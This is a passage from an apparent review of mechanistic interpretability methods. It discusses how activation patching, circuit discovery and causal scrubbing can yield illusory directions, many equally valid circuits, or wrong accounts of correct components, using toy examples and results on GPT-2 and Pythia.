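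A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a direction is right, because the illusory direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state and would pass. The comparison also doesn't settle whether to call an effect an illusion when the whole state lacks it. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", while Tanyel and Ayvaz leave the question open.

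### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

Patching a dormant direction puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such states in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply.

Departures from natural states are hard to avoid. Suppose all natural states lie inside a circle of radius $r$. If we take the first coordinate from a state at the right edge and the second from a state at the top, the combined state is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found departures in practice with three common techniques, including a version of DAS.

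They call a departure harmless if it doesn't change what the later layers compute, for example because it lies entirely in disconnected directions. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They show this in a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to two class B examples.

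| Example | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, both | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so someone who looked only at the answers would count them as equally successful. The first patch works only through the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural examples. The second works through the first unit, as a real class A example does.

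A hidden pathway can also cause errors in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patch gives class A when a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above that, the network outputs a third class, which would normally require a signal above 1. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in several contexts and reporting any departure that isn't confined to disconnected directions.

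Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is no problem if a researcher claims only that a direction can control the output, but it is a serious problem if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction. Much of the disagreement between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. comes from this difference.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce departures by adding a term to the training objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. But they acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway and that they have no principled way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

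Distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether a patch's success is genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the patches that had depended on them tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. One likely reason is that a planted pathway lets a small change switch the answer.

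When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

They propose looking later in the network instead. Their test repeats the patch while keeping later MLP neurons within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When individual neurons left their normal range, the test identified most of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

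In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successes for each standard kind of patch, including DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz found frequent excess, but the two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Liu and Chen checked only MLP neurons at the final position, so they would miss effects through attention. They also flagged a patch only if unnatural activity supplied more than the model's typical preference for an answer, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz counted any significant excess.

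### Which checks to run, and in what order

The following order puts the cheap checks that can rule out a direction first.

1. Train the direction on many pairs of prompts and test it on new ones, with different names and templates or different facts.
2. Copy the whole state at the same place. Report both effects as changes in logits and as flipped answers. If the whole state has no effect, the direction is not yet evidence that the model uses that place.
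3. If the direction exceeds the whole state, retrain it to match the whole-state effect and see how much of the excess remains.
4. Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it. This is easiest in the residual stream.
5. Repeat the patch in other contexts, with later attention held fixed, and with later neurons kept in their natural range.
6. For a direction inside an MLP, patch the connected part alone and state whether it has been rescaled. Skip this in a network with a single output.

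Both sides could probably accept the first and fourth checks. Wu and colleagues ask for the first, and Makelov and colleagues did it for IOI. Makelov and colleagues recommend the kind of evidence the fourth provides, and Wu and colleagues traced the position signal through seven kinds of location. Neither side has reason to dispute the measurements from the second and third, but they may still disagree about what an effect without whole-state support means. The fifth fits the advice Potts gave with Grant and colleagues. Wu and colleagues reject the sixth as a way to decide whether a direction is illusory, and the toy network shows that this check isn't enough on its own. In GPT-2 small's MLP, the sixth check's result agrees with whole-state patching, which doesn't depend on how one splits or rescales the direction.

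## Different circuits that pass the same tests

A learned direction can strongly affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Similarly, if two circuits with different components both pass the tests, we can't tell from their scores which one the model relies on, or whether it relies on both.

### Two pathways that both work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability data can often fit several incompatible explanations equally well. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper considers interpretability's problem deeper than the salmon study's, which correcting for the number of comparisons would have fixed.

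Its simplest example is a two-component version of the OR model. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is

$$Y = A \lor B$$

so $Y$ always equals $X$. Ablating a component sets it to 0. The circuit {A} alone still outputs $X$, and so does {B}. Both are faithful, and neither can lose its only component. A preference for small circuits can't choose between them, since swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

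Intervening on a single component separates the candidates. Component A is already ablated in the circuit {B}, so setting A to some value has no effect there, but it may have an effect in the model.

| Intervention | Model's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X (wrong) | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 (wrong) | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
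| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 (wrong) | X |

Setting A to 1 is the same as patching in its value from a run with $X = 1$. This rules out {B}, and setting B to 1 rules out {A}. Only {A, B} is right in every row.

{A} and {B} also fail completeness, as Wang and colleagues defined it, on the rows with 0, just as half of the original OR model did. The three original criteria therefore single out one circuit here, {A, B}. The tie arises when someone looks only for the smallest faithful circuit.

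Completeness doesn't always distinguish between circuits, even when every subset can be checked. In Niels and Iván's toy model, the circuits with and without the two cancelling constants both passed all three criteria.

If at least one candidate circuit passes every test, testing another intervention can shrink the set of circuits that pass them all but never enlarge it. In the OR example we know which interventions to test, but in a large network, where redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an open problem. Until they are found, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of circuits that fit, instead of only the one the method returned.

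### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a tiny network, researchers can list every circuit that works. A 2025 study did this, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes it as the most systematic demonstration that valid explanations are not unique. The researchers trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections, so there are $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, ways to choose which ones to keep. They ran each possible circuit as its own network, with everything else deleted, and called it perfect if it got every validation example right.

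One network contained 85 perfect circuits, most of which also allowed more than one reading of what their neurons compute. Across many such networks trained on various logic gates, the average was 52, and it fell to 29 when the researchers added noise to the training inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarizes the result as many incompatible circuits remaining even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality, which favors the sparsest circuits. Testing for completeness would presumably have rejected many of the 85 circuits, as it rejects {A}, but they were counted using accuracy alone.

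A network with six hidden neurons has more capacity than XOR needs, which may partly explain why it has so many valid explanations. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

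In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in real language models, mainly GPT-2 small. Their search learns which edges to keep and sets the signal on every other edge to zero. It rewards circuits that give right answers, are small, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. These are two of the circuits they found for IOI.

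| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46. They also found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies above 91% on a docstring task and several grammatical tasks.

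They use a counting argument to explain why there are so many circuits. If each edge adds its own small contribution to the output, a circuit gives the right answer whenever the contributions it keeps add up to enough. A set of 32,000 edges has so many subsets that many of them will reach nearly the same sum. The argument shows that such circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of them.

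The 4.1% figure may also overstate how different the circuits are. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits had 929 edges on average, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. Random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no edge across all 20. A circuit of only those 11 edges got more than 90% of prompts right, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit added less than ten percentage points. Because a measure of overlap gives every edge the same weight, much of the difference between the circuits could come from edges that add little.

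Three of the 11 edges form a chain that scored 86.7% by itself. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, so it lowers the logits of names it attends to. The chain gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends to all positions equally. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's only once, leaving the right name with the higher logit. If this is correct, the chain solves the task by a shortcut. In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit.

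Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain if the edges form a chain, because removing one should already stop the signal. When the researchers banned all three edges, their search found no circuit for IOI with accuracy above 80%. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

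The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that A and B are independent pathways. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%. In the OR model, by contrast, removing {A} leaves {B} working. So either A and B both depend on edges they share, or removing one disrupts the other. The three-edge chain could account for this, because removing it alone lowers the full model's accuracy to 31%. If so, the low score for the rest of the model is evidence about those three edges, but only weak evidence about the other thousand.

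### What changes when the search runs again

ACDC can return different circuits even without a penalty, because it tests edges one at a time in an order that depends on the arbitrary numbering of heads within a layer. When Chen and colleagues changed the order of the heads and kept the pruning threshold and patched values the same, ACDC returned IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run.

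Some of this variation comes from the way a method scores edges. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set. They compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and record, at each step, an activation $a^k$ and its gradient $g^k$ (how strongly a small change in the activation would affect the output). They combine these differently:

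$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 1 and the activation doesn't change. In the second, the gradient is 0 and the activation rises by 2. CEAP scores the activation 0 because the activation changes only when it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG scores it 1 because EAP-IG spreads the change evenly over both steps.

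On three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the overlap between circuits found on different sets of prompts was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about equal. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful as EAP-IG's. The models and prompt distributions stayed the same, so part of the disagreement between runs was due to the method.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts used various templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible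 to find because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Low overlap alone is weak evidence for these conclusions, since circuits A and B share few edges on the same prompts. The grouping by template is better evidence, because random instability wouldn't produce it.

The training objective also affects how much the circuits overlap. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, to find IOI circuits. When they trained it only to score the right name above the wrong one, overlaps were as low as 6%. The lowest overlap was 34% when they trained it to match the model's probabilities for every token. The second objective is stricter, so fewer circuits satisfy it.

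### One mechanism or several

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether structural differences of this kind matter. In the main task, a model continues a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

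Depending on the model, two circuits from the same band shared between 38% and 80% of their edges. Circuits from different bands shared 1 to 3 percentage points less. This difference was statistically reliable, and someone could have taken it as a sign that the models process rare and common words differently.

If so, edges that ACDC found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. To check, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and tested the result on every condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The researchers also ran ACDC three times on one band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but each circuit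 did as well on the other runs' prompts as on those from its own run.

They also copied residual-stream states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. A control supports these tests. In small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the tests detected that the rules used different components, which direct ablation had already shown.

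This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that all the circuits for a given model contain one mechanism, since {A} and {B} in the OR model would also work perfectly on each other's inputs. The best support for a single mechanism is the overlap between the circuits. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The edges common to all five disproportionately involved heads of kinds that earlier research had linked to copying repeated sequences.

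Mahale (2026) comes to a different conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which asks whether two competent analysts required to document the same system under the EU's AI Act would file the same explanation. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

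The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common description (41%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it mainly in the late layers. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. For circuits of equal size, the described layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

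Mahale compares how the circuits behave to address the possible objection that they are merely different versions of one mechanism. On average, two circuits disagreed 39.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies compared circuits of different quality. If two circuits each give the model's answer on 95% of prompts, they can disagree with each other on at most 10%. Conversely, if the 39.7% counts prompts on which two circuits behave differently, the average circuit in Mahale's collection must differ from the model on at least about a fifth of prompts, so many of them are poor circuits for IOI.

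This is unsurprising given how Mahale selected circuits. About half were selected using comprehensiveness, a metric that normally measures the damage from removing a circuit, not whether the circuit can do the task alone. A third of the circuits had only ten edges. All of Mahale's search methods also rank edges by gradients, and on the copying task such rankings did badly at small circuit sizes. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits as small as ACDC's were right on at most 15% of prompts, while ACDC's were right on at least 88%.

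Mahale has shown that an analyst who chooses among published settings can end up with circuits that differ in both structure and behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has shown that circuits from one method with fixed settings can differ in structure and still do the task equally well. To find out whether the good circuits in Mahale's collection share a mechanism, one would first have to discard the unfaithful ones, then change a single component, as in the OR example, and check which circuits still predict what the model does. Comparing the circuits' answers would not help, because faithful circuits have to agree on most of them.

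### Redundancy, noise or a loose question

Two searches can return different circuits because the model has several pathways, because the search is unreliable, or because the researcher's question has more than one correct answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly separates estimation errors from cases where the evidence fits more than one explanation, and recommends richer interventions when pathways are redundant. The following observations help tell the causes apart.

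| Cause | What points to it |
|---|---|
| Redundancy in the model | Removing either circuit does little damage, but removing both breaks the task |
| Noise in the search | Circuits differ between runs on the same kind of prompt, and a better scoring method or more data makes them more alike |
| A question put too loosely | Circuits become more alike, or some of them drop out, once the researcher fixes the template or asks for more than the right answer |

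Noise is the easiest of these to check, because you only need to run the search again. In the Pythia circuits, about 90% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in just one of three runs, whereas most edges common to all conditions appeared in all three. A simple remedy is to keep only the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But noise and redundancy can occur together. If a model has two equally good pathways, a small change in the prompts can decide which one a search keeps, so an edge that appears in only some runs isn't necessarily useless.

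A loosely defined task may make a model's circuits look redundant when they are not. Suppose a model uses one pathway when the correct name comes first and another when it comes second. A search on prompts that mix the two orders may then return various combinations of the pathways, although neither can replace the other. Testing each circuit separately on each name order would reveal this.

The removal test for circuits A and B has to leave the 96 edges they share in place, because removing those may break both circuits at once. The test would remove the 1,062 edges found only in A, then instead the 1,193 found only in B, and finally both sets together. If the model still gets the right name after each separate removal but fails when both sets are gone, the two circuits contain alternative pathways. If it still gets the right name with both sets gone, either those edges are unnecessary or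 something outside both circuits can take their place.

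## A correct set of components with a wrong account of what they do

A researcher can find exactly the components a model uses and still be wrong about the algorithm they carry out. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores can't reveal this error, because their formulas don't include the researcher's account of the algorithm.

### A component that prefers the first name

In a hypothetical model, only one component matters for IOI, and the circuit $C$ is that component. At the end of the prompt, it raises the logit of whichever name came first by 4 relative to the other name's, and ablating it makes the two logits equal. A researcher tests it only on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the first name is always the right answer.

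| Test | Values compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $F(M) = 4$ and $F(C) = 4$ | 0 |
| Completeness, with $K$ empty | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| Completeness, with $K = C$ | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Minimality | 0 without the component and 4 with it | 4 |

The circuit has only two subsets, so here the researcher can check completeness in full. Every result is as good as it could be.

The researcher now explains that the component finds the name that is not repeated. On these prompts that name is always Mary, so the account fits every output. But swapping the first two names gives the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still Mary, so the account predicts a logit difference of +4. The component raises John's logit instead, and the actual difference is −4.

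The three tests wouldn't expose the error on the swapped prompts either. On those prompts, $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are both −4, so the gaps are still 0, and removing the component still changes the score by 4. More varied prompts help only if someone compares what the account predicts for them with what the model does.

Wang and colleagues would have noticed an error this crude, because their prompts used both name orders and GPT-2 small nearly always predicted the right name. But an account that included only the S-inhibition heads' name signal, and left out their stronger position signal, would have fitted ordinary IOI sentences.

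### Hundreds of accounts of one circuit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which counted 85 perfect circuits for XOR in one small network, also counted the accounts that fitted each circuit. The researchers went through each circuit layer by layer. They divided each neuron's activations into a low group, meaning 0, and a high group, meaning 1, and recorded which logic gate that division matched.

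One neuron can match several logic gates, depending on which activations we count as 1. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as 1, and AND if we count only those above 0.7. Both accounts are consistent with all of its activations, but OR ignores the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, and AND ignores the difference between 0.1 and 0.5.

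The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent accounts each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because the search matched each gate only to a single neuron, never to a group. The median number of accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two, and no network had exactly one account.

These accounts only had to match activations on ordinary inputs. Patching is a stricter test, but it can also leave many accounts to choose from. The researchers started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when patched. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

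XOR is unusually easy to fit because it has only four distinct inputs. A language model task has far more, and a false account could fail on any of them. But the researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

To test by patching whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a rotation of the hidden state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the translation an alignment map and ask what happens if it can be any reversible function. The researcher applies the map to the hidden states from two runs, swaps the entries that stand for a variable, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. The test measures how often the network's answer matches the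 algorithm's answer after the same swap.

They proved that some alignment map passes this test perfectly for any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
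5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very demanding. The paper shows that the second is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a hidden state produced by only one input identifies that input. A complicated enough map can use that state to compute what the algorithm would do, then move the network to a state that gives the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve information about the input and turn the final state into an output.

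The experiments show that such maps can be learned. For IOI, the account had a single variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The experiments used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the weights were random, the account scored 100% on the test in models of every size. A model with random weights can't do IOI, so the account is false of it. These models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the result goes beyond the theorem. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's ability to do the task.

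One reply is that the flexible maps are overfitted. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme case, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. The learned maps did badly when the training and test sentences used different names, but they worked on new data of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the overfitting. The maps in the experiments also didn't work for every algorithm. On a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, an account in which the network first copies one of the objects stayed near 50% with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

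Another reply is to allow only linear maps. That rules out the construction in the proof, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, since some models may store information nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also fit a false account, using two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A natural account is that the model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and uses a variable for whether to carry a 1. If so, patching the carry variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which has one, should give 81.

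DAS with ordinary rotations could not find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map, which also stretches and skews two of the rotated coordinates, found one. But the map seems to have combined two unrelated directions, one that separates problems with a carry from those without and another that raises or lowers the answer by ten. Removing both coordinates from the model reduced its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though self-repair could hide some of the damage. The same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible account of addition would include.

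The problem resembles the subspace illusion, except that the direction that changes the output does not have to be dormant. The model may use that direction for something else on other inputs.

### Causal scrubbing and what it lets through

Causal scrubbing does use the account of what the components do, because it swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the account is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced the method, also replaces the activation of any component that supposedly doesn't matter with one from a random input.

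The method makes all the swaps the account allows at once, working backwards from the output, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of performance that remains, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the right answers.

Redwood Research tested a three-part account of a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The first part described what three attention heads check, and the other two described how those heads get their information. The first part scored 88% when tested with one of the other parts and 84% with the other, while all three together scored 72%. A more detailed account permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, so a vague account with a higher score isn't necessarily better.

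The results for induction were more damaging. The usual account, in which one head records the previous token and another finds an earlier match, recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. After several corrections, such as having the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, the account recovered 86%. One of the researchers later called the group's results for IOI "mediocre" and admitted they were unsure how to interpret the percentages in general. The negative results contributed to the group's decision to stop working on interpretability.

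A low score is good evidence that an account is wrong or incomplete, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is right, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. In the first-name example, if the names are always Mary and John and the first one is always right, any two prompts with the same unrepeated name also have the same first name. Swapping the component's output between them changes nothing, so the false account scores 100%.

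The false account can pass the test even on a dataset with both name orders in equal numbers. The intact model's logit difference is then +4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half. The false account permits replacing the component's output with its output on any prompt that has the same right answer. The right name comes first in half of those prompts and second in the other half. After the swaps, the logit difference is still +4 half the time and −4 half the time, so the average loss is unchanged. But the model's answer changes on many individual prompts, and comparing the intact and scrubbed models prompt by prompt would show this.

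Redwood Research describes two other ways for a bad account to score well:

- An account may omit components that work against the behaviour, such as the IOI circuit's negative name movers, and so give too much credit to the components it includes.
- Two components may vary together in a way that harms performance. An account that treats them as independent breaks this link when it samples them separately, and the scrubbed model does better than it should.

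The proposed remedy is an adversary who adds detail to the account wherever doing so would change the score most.

Causal scrubbing also tests an account only at the account's own level of detail. If the account treats "sort the list" as one step, it passes no matter which sorting method the model uses. A comment on the post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that causal scrubbing can tell quicksort from merge sort if the account lists quicksort's steps separately. The swaps for those steps would then damage a model that uses merge sort.

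### Checking each step of the account

Causal scrubbing checks only the final output, so an account's intermediate steps might not correspond to anything in the model. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms that check those steps as well. The researcher writes the account as a program with one step for each stage of the model, and supplies two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from symbols back to activations.

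| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program from the start up to step $i$ | The model's translated activations after stage $i$ |
| Component equivalence | Only step $i$, on the model's translated activations from the stage before | The model's translated activations after stage $i$ |
| Prefix replaceability | The program up to step $i$, then the rest of the model | The model's final answer |
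| Component replaceability | The model with only stage $i$ replaced by step $i$ | The model's final answer |

Each match must hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ on inputs from a given distribution. The researcher can estimate $\epsilon$ with little compute by counting mismatches in a test set and calculating a confidence interval.

The first and third axioms are there because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 10%, even though each step looks fine when tested separately. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a small model that does modular addition included the kind of evidence needed for the second and fourth axioms, but none for the first and third.

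They applied the axioms to that model and to one that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In their account, the second model's early layers read the clauses and its later layers try the possible combinations of true and false, of which there are at most 32. Both are small models trained for one task, so it is unclear how easily anyone could write such a program for a language model.

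Unlike the original three criteria, these axioms can refute an account. But as with causal scrubbing, the result depends on the choice of inputs. In the first-name example, the program's step is "return the name that is not repeated". On the original prompts, the step and the component's translated output both give Mary, so all four axioms hold with no errors. They fail on the swapped prompts, where the step still returns Mary but the translated output is John. The axioms also set no limit on how complicated the translations can be, so a very flexible translation could itself perform the computation attributed to the program, much like a very flexible alignment map. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

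### Predictions on new inputs

All these tests are more informative on inputs where competing accounts predict different results. In the first-name example, one swapped prompt does more to distinguish between the accounts than a thousand more prompts of the original kind.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain why an account should help with such predictions. In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. Suppose the account is that the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results. A child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should then succeed with arrows straight away. If the child fails, the account was too general, and at best it described a comparison that works for some kinds of picture. For language models, they cite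 Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then better predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave a price in Turkish lira.

The account of how a sparse model counts brackets, which correctly predicted the model's errors on long lists, also passed a test of this kind. But correct predictions about outputs don't confirm every step of an account. Quicksort and merge sort return the same result for every list, so only a test of the intermediate steps can show which one a model uses.

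### What it takes for an account to be correct

Researchers disagree about whether an account that passes all such tests could still be false. Some think an account is as correct as an explanation can be if it predicts the result of every relevant intervention. Others think it must also describe what happens in the intact model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the strongest case for the first view. They hold that explaining something causally means identifying what makes a difference to it, showing what would happen if things were different, and making control possible in principle. An algorithm that fits a network through an alignment map does all of this, no matter how strange the map is. They therefore accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues and keep their own definition of implementing an algorithm. They argue that anyone who rejects the strange maps needs a further principle, such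 as a theory of which descriptions are natural.

They test this view on a hard case of their own, which involves two ways to do the task with two pairs of pictures.

| Network | First intermediate value | Second intermediate value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}$ | Does pair 1 match? | Does pair 2 match? | Are the two values equal? |
| $\mathcal{M}^*$ | Does pair 1 match? | Is the relation the same in both pairs? | Copy the second value |

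$\mathcal{M}^*$ does not separately compute whether pair 2 matches, but its two values together determine this. For example, if pair 1 matches and the relation is the same in both pairs, pair 2 must match. A reversible translation therefore turns $\mathcal{M}^*$ into $\mathcal{M}$, so by their definition $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements the algorithm of $\mathcal{M}$.

They admit that many people would find this wrong, and they explain that reaction as an intuition about what makes an explanation good. For a single, precisely defined behaviour of one system, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand than an account that fits. But researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a strange translation is unlikely to help with that. So even on this view, a good account should not only fit but also use variables that are native to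 how the system works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the second view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a model's structure contains a unique explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". Their stricter kind of faithfulness, explanatory faithfulness, is how closely a researcher's account matches the ur-explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, which must be about the network itself, refer to real entities within it, trace a continuous causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

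*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a model and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the model represents each variable. *Parasite Features* concludes that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, because the carry variable passed this test even though the model apparently added numbers in some other way.

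Anyone who holds the second view has to explain what makes one account the real one, which is difficult. *Parasite Features* relies on two directions being "causally independent" in the intact model, but concedes that causal independence is hard to define for a neural network. The XOR results also make it harder to defend the idea of a unique explanation, since two algorithms passed the same patching test in the same network.

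The two views often agree, depending on which interventions count as relevant. In the first-name example, intervening on the input by swapping the names refutes the account on either view. If the carry variable were the model's only means of carrying, removing it should have ruined many additions, but it didn't. Someone who counts ablation as relevant can therefore doubt that account without a theory of what is natural.

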